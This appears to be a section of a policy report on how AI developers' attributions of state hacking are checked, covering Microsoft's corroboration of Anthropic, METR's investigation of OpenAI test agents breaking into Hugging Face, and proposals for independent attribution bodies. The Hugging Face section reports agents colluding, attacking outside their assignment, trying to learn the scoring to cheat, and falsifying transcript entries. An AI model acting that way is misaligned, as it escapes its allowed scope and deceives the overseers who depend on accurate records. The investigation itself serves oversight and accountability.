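Microsoft gave the most substantial outside support in any of the four cases. Microsoft (2026) attributed the hotel Wi-Fi campaign, which it calls CaptiveCrunch, to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, the group that Anthropic had linked to GTG-20006. Microsoft runs the email and sign-in systems that the hackers attacked, so it has evidence that Anthropic lacks. It based its judgement on similarities in phishing methods, email copying, and choice of victims. It also acknowledged that the campaign resembled one by Forest Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military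 intelligence, but still chose Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic had not discussed that alternative.

However, Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support". If Anthropic supplied some of the evidence for Microsoft's attribution, Anthropic's later statement that its own view was "consistent with public reporting" would be partly circular. Microsoft or Anthropic could have settled this by listing what it had known before the two companies spoke.

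The security firm ReliaQuest wrote about part of the campaign eight days before Microsoft did. According to Microsoft, ReliaQuest thought the hackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, while Anthropic found a particular interest in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Both may be right, since a firm that protects companies will mostly see attacks on companies. The difference is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that ReliaQuest did not copy Anthropic's conclusions.

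A developer can learn from a tip where to look. When an outsider's findings match the developer's, the conclusion is more likely to be right, to the extent that neither side borrowed from the other. In a test, an outsider examines the developer's own records and is free to reach a different conclusion. None of these four cases included a test. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that security experts had largely applauded Anthropic's September report, but those experts could not check its conclusions against Anthropic's records.

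### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate what the agents had done and why, in one of the most thorough tests so far of an AI developer's records.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe in detail the access OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually spent six days in its offices, questioned nine of its researchers, and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

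They also checked how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Anthropic's September report gives no such estimate for any of its attributions.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined in anyway.

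The investigators also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. This matters for preventing a repeat, because locking away the solutions would not have removed that motive.

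METR could say which models were responsible but not whether OpenAI was at fault, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the adequacy of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's plans to fix it. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems in the following days. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, chooses its own questions and can demand records.

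OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions and, to their credit, disclosed this concern, but reviewers who depend on being invited back are not fully independent.

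Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Having another company's model reread a sample would have been a sensible precaution, if OpenAI had agreed.

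*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) says that "two independent testing organizations" analysed the incident, counting Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, because Greenblatt works there. The two organisations produced one report from one set of records, so their work amounts to one check. Hugging Face provided a partial second check by publishing its own timeline, which agrees with METR's finding that the agents lost their access on 13 July.

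A court could take up some of the questions METR had agreed not to ask, because it can order a company to produce internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. But lawsuits take years, and if the two sides settle, most of the evidence may never become public.

### Proposals for an independent body

METR wants outside researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents involving AI agents. People made similar proposals about cyberattacks by states years before AI companies published threat reports.

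Microsoft was the most prominent advocate of an independent organisation that would examine attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for one in February 2017, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. He compared its role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), written by John Davis and colleagues and commissioned by Microsoft, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts that would investigate major cyberattacks at the victims' request and publish its findings and methods. The consortium would exclude governments, so no state could block an inquiry from within.

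In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that international law should require a government that publicly blames another state for a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation. Unlike the UN norm, this rule would be binding, but it would apply only to governments, not to companies such as Anthropic.

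None of the three was designed with AI developers' records in mind. The table applies them to a case where the main evidence is a developer's records of its users' conversations. The entries on payment and acceptance are partly inference.

| Proposal | Who would see user data | Who would pay | Would accused states accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's organisation | Its experts, including some from governments | Probably governments and companies | Only if they had a say in it, and perhaps not then |
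| RAND's consortium | Experts from companies and universities | Probably companies and foundations | Unlikely, since they would have no seat |
| Eichensehr's rule | Anyone, if the government published it | The accusing government | Probably, but the accusers object |

User data would be the hardest problem for either body. RAND's consortium would depend on the victim's consent, which works when the evidence is on the victim's computers. In an AI developer's case, much of the evidence is in the suspect's conversations, and the suspect will not consent. If Microsoft's organisation included Chinese government experts, they could learn how Anthropic links accounts. If a proxy reseller was involved, they might also read the conversations of unrelated customers, some of whom could be critics of Beijing. If the organisation excluded Chinese government experts, Beijing could easily dismiss its findings.

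A state may reject the findings of even a body it has joined. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed Syria's government for an attack with the nerve agent sarin. The next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the investigation's renewal. In 2018 the organisation's members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify culprits itself, and Russia and Syria rejected its findings too. The investigators could still persuade undecided countries, which may be the most such a body can achieve.

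Funding can create conflicts of interest. Microsoft is a frequent target of state hackers and sells security products, and the American government pays for much of RAND's research. A body that checked AI developers would be more credible if every developer had to fund it by a fixed formula and none could withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding.

China and Russia could hardly object to Eichensehr's rule, because they already demand evidence whenever someone accuses them. The resistance has come from the governments that make most of the accusations. Eichensehr criticised the United States, Britain and France for blocking such standards, which they oppose because they want to protect their intelligence sources and decide how much to reveal. If the rule had also covered accusations against companies, the American agencies would have had to say in their September 2026 advisory which claims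 about distillation they had verified themselves.

No general attribution body has taken hold, mainly because nobody with the evidence has to share it. Governments like to choose when to make accusations. Companies get more publicity from their own reports than they would from supplying evidence for somebody else's. The closest thing to a successor is the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 with backing from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation. It has mainly helped charities defend themselves and recorded the harm attacks cause, leaving attribution to others.

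### Whether competing reports are enough

Some people think a central body is unnecessary because companies, journalists and universities already check each other. Eichensehr agrees with much of this. She thinks an international body should add to the present system rather than replace it, since many accusers with different sources can confirm each other's findings or expose mistakes. A single body could be slow, and a state or sponsor that captured it would control the only official answer.

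Outside checking worked well in 2016. The security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into the computers of the Democratic National Committee. The next day someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone. Two of CrowdStrike's competitors, Fidelis and Mandiant, examined malware from the intrusion and agreed with CrowdStrike, even though they had something to gain by proving it wrong. American prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers.

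Security companies could check each other's findings because malware can be copied and handed to a rival. An AI developer can't share its users' conversations so freely, so its competitors can rarely test its claims. When Anthropic accused Chinese state hackers in November 2025, its many critics included Yann LeCun, who was at a competing company. None of them had the records, so they could object to the missing evidence but couldn't tell whether the accusation was wrong.

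Outside checks could be more informative when the same actor uses two companies' models. In the Central African case, OpenAI saw the translations and press summaries, and Anthropic saw the contracts and appraisals. If each company had written down who it thought the user worked for before talking to the other, and published that judgement, readers would have had two fairly independent opinions without seeing any conversations. The opinions would not have been completely independent, though, because All Eyes on Wagner had given both companies a name.

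When an actor uses only one company's model, a reviewer has to look at that company's records. METR showed that this is practical, since three people learned a great deal in six days. But METR read the work of OpenAI's own agents, while a reviewer of the Emirati case would read a customer's conversations, including personal files on journalists and members of the European Parliament. The reviewer should therefore work on the company's premises and take no copies. The company would also need legal advice on whether it may show a customer's messages to a contractor.

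If companies must have every case they publish audited, they may also decide to publish fewer. Martin reported that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting threats and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone gives them a reason to continue or requires it.

A developer could limit this burden by letting a reviewer pick two or three of its accusations against states or competitors each year, after publication. The investigators would not know in advance which ones, so they would have to prepare every case for review. The reviewer should first see the evidence without the developer's conclusion and write a separate judgement. The developer should also agree beforehand to publish the result, including any disagreement, since otherwise it could release only the reviews that went well.
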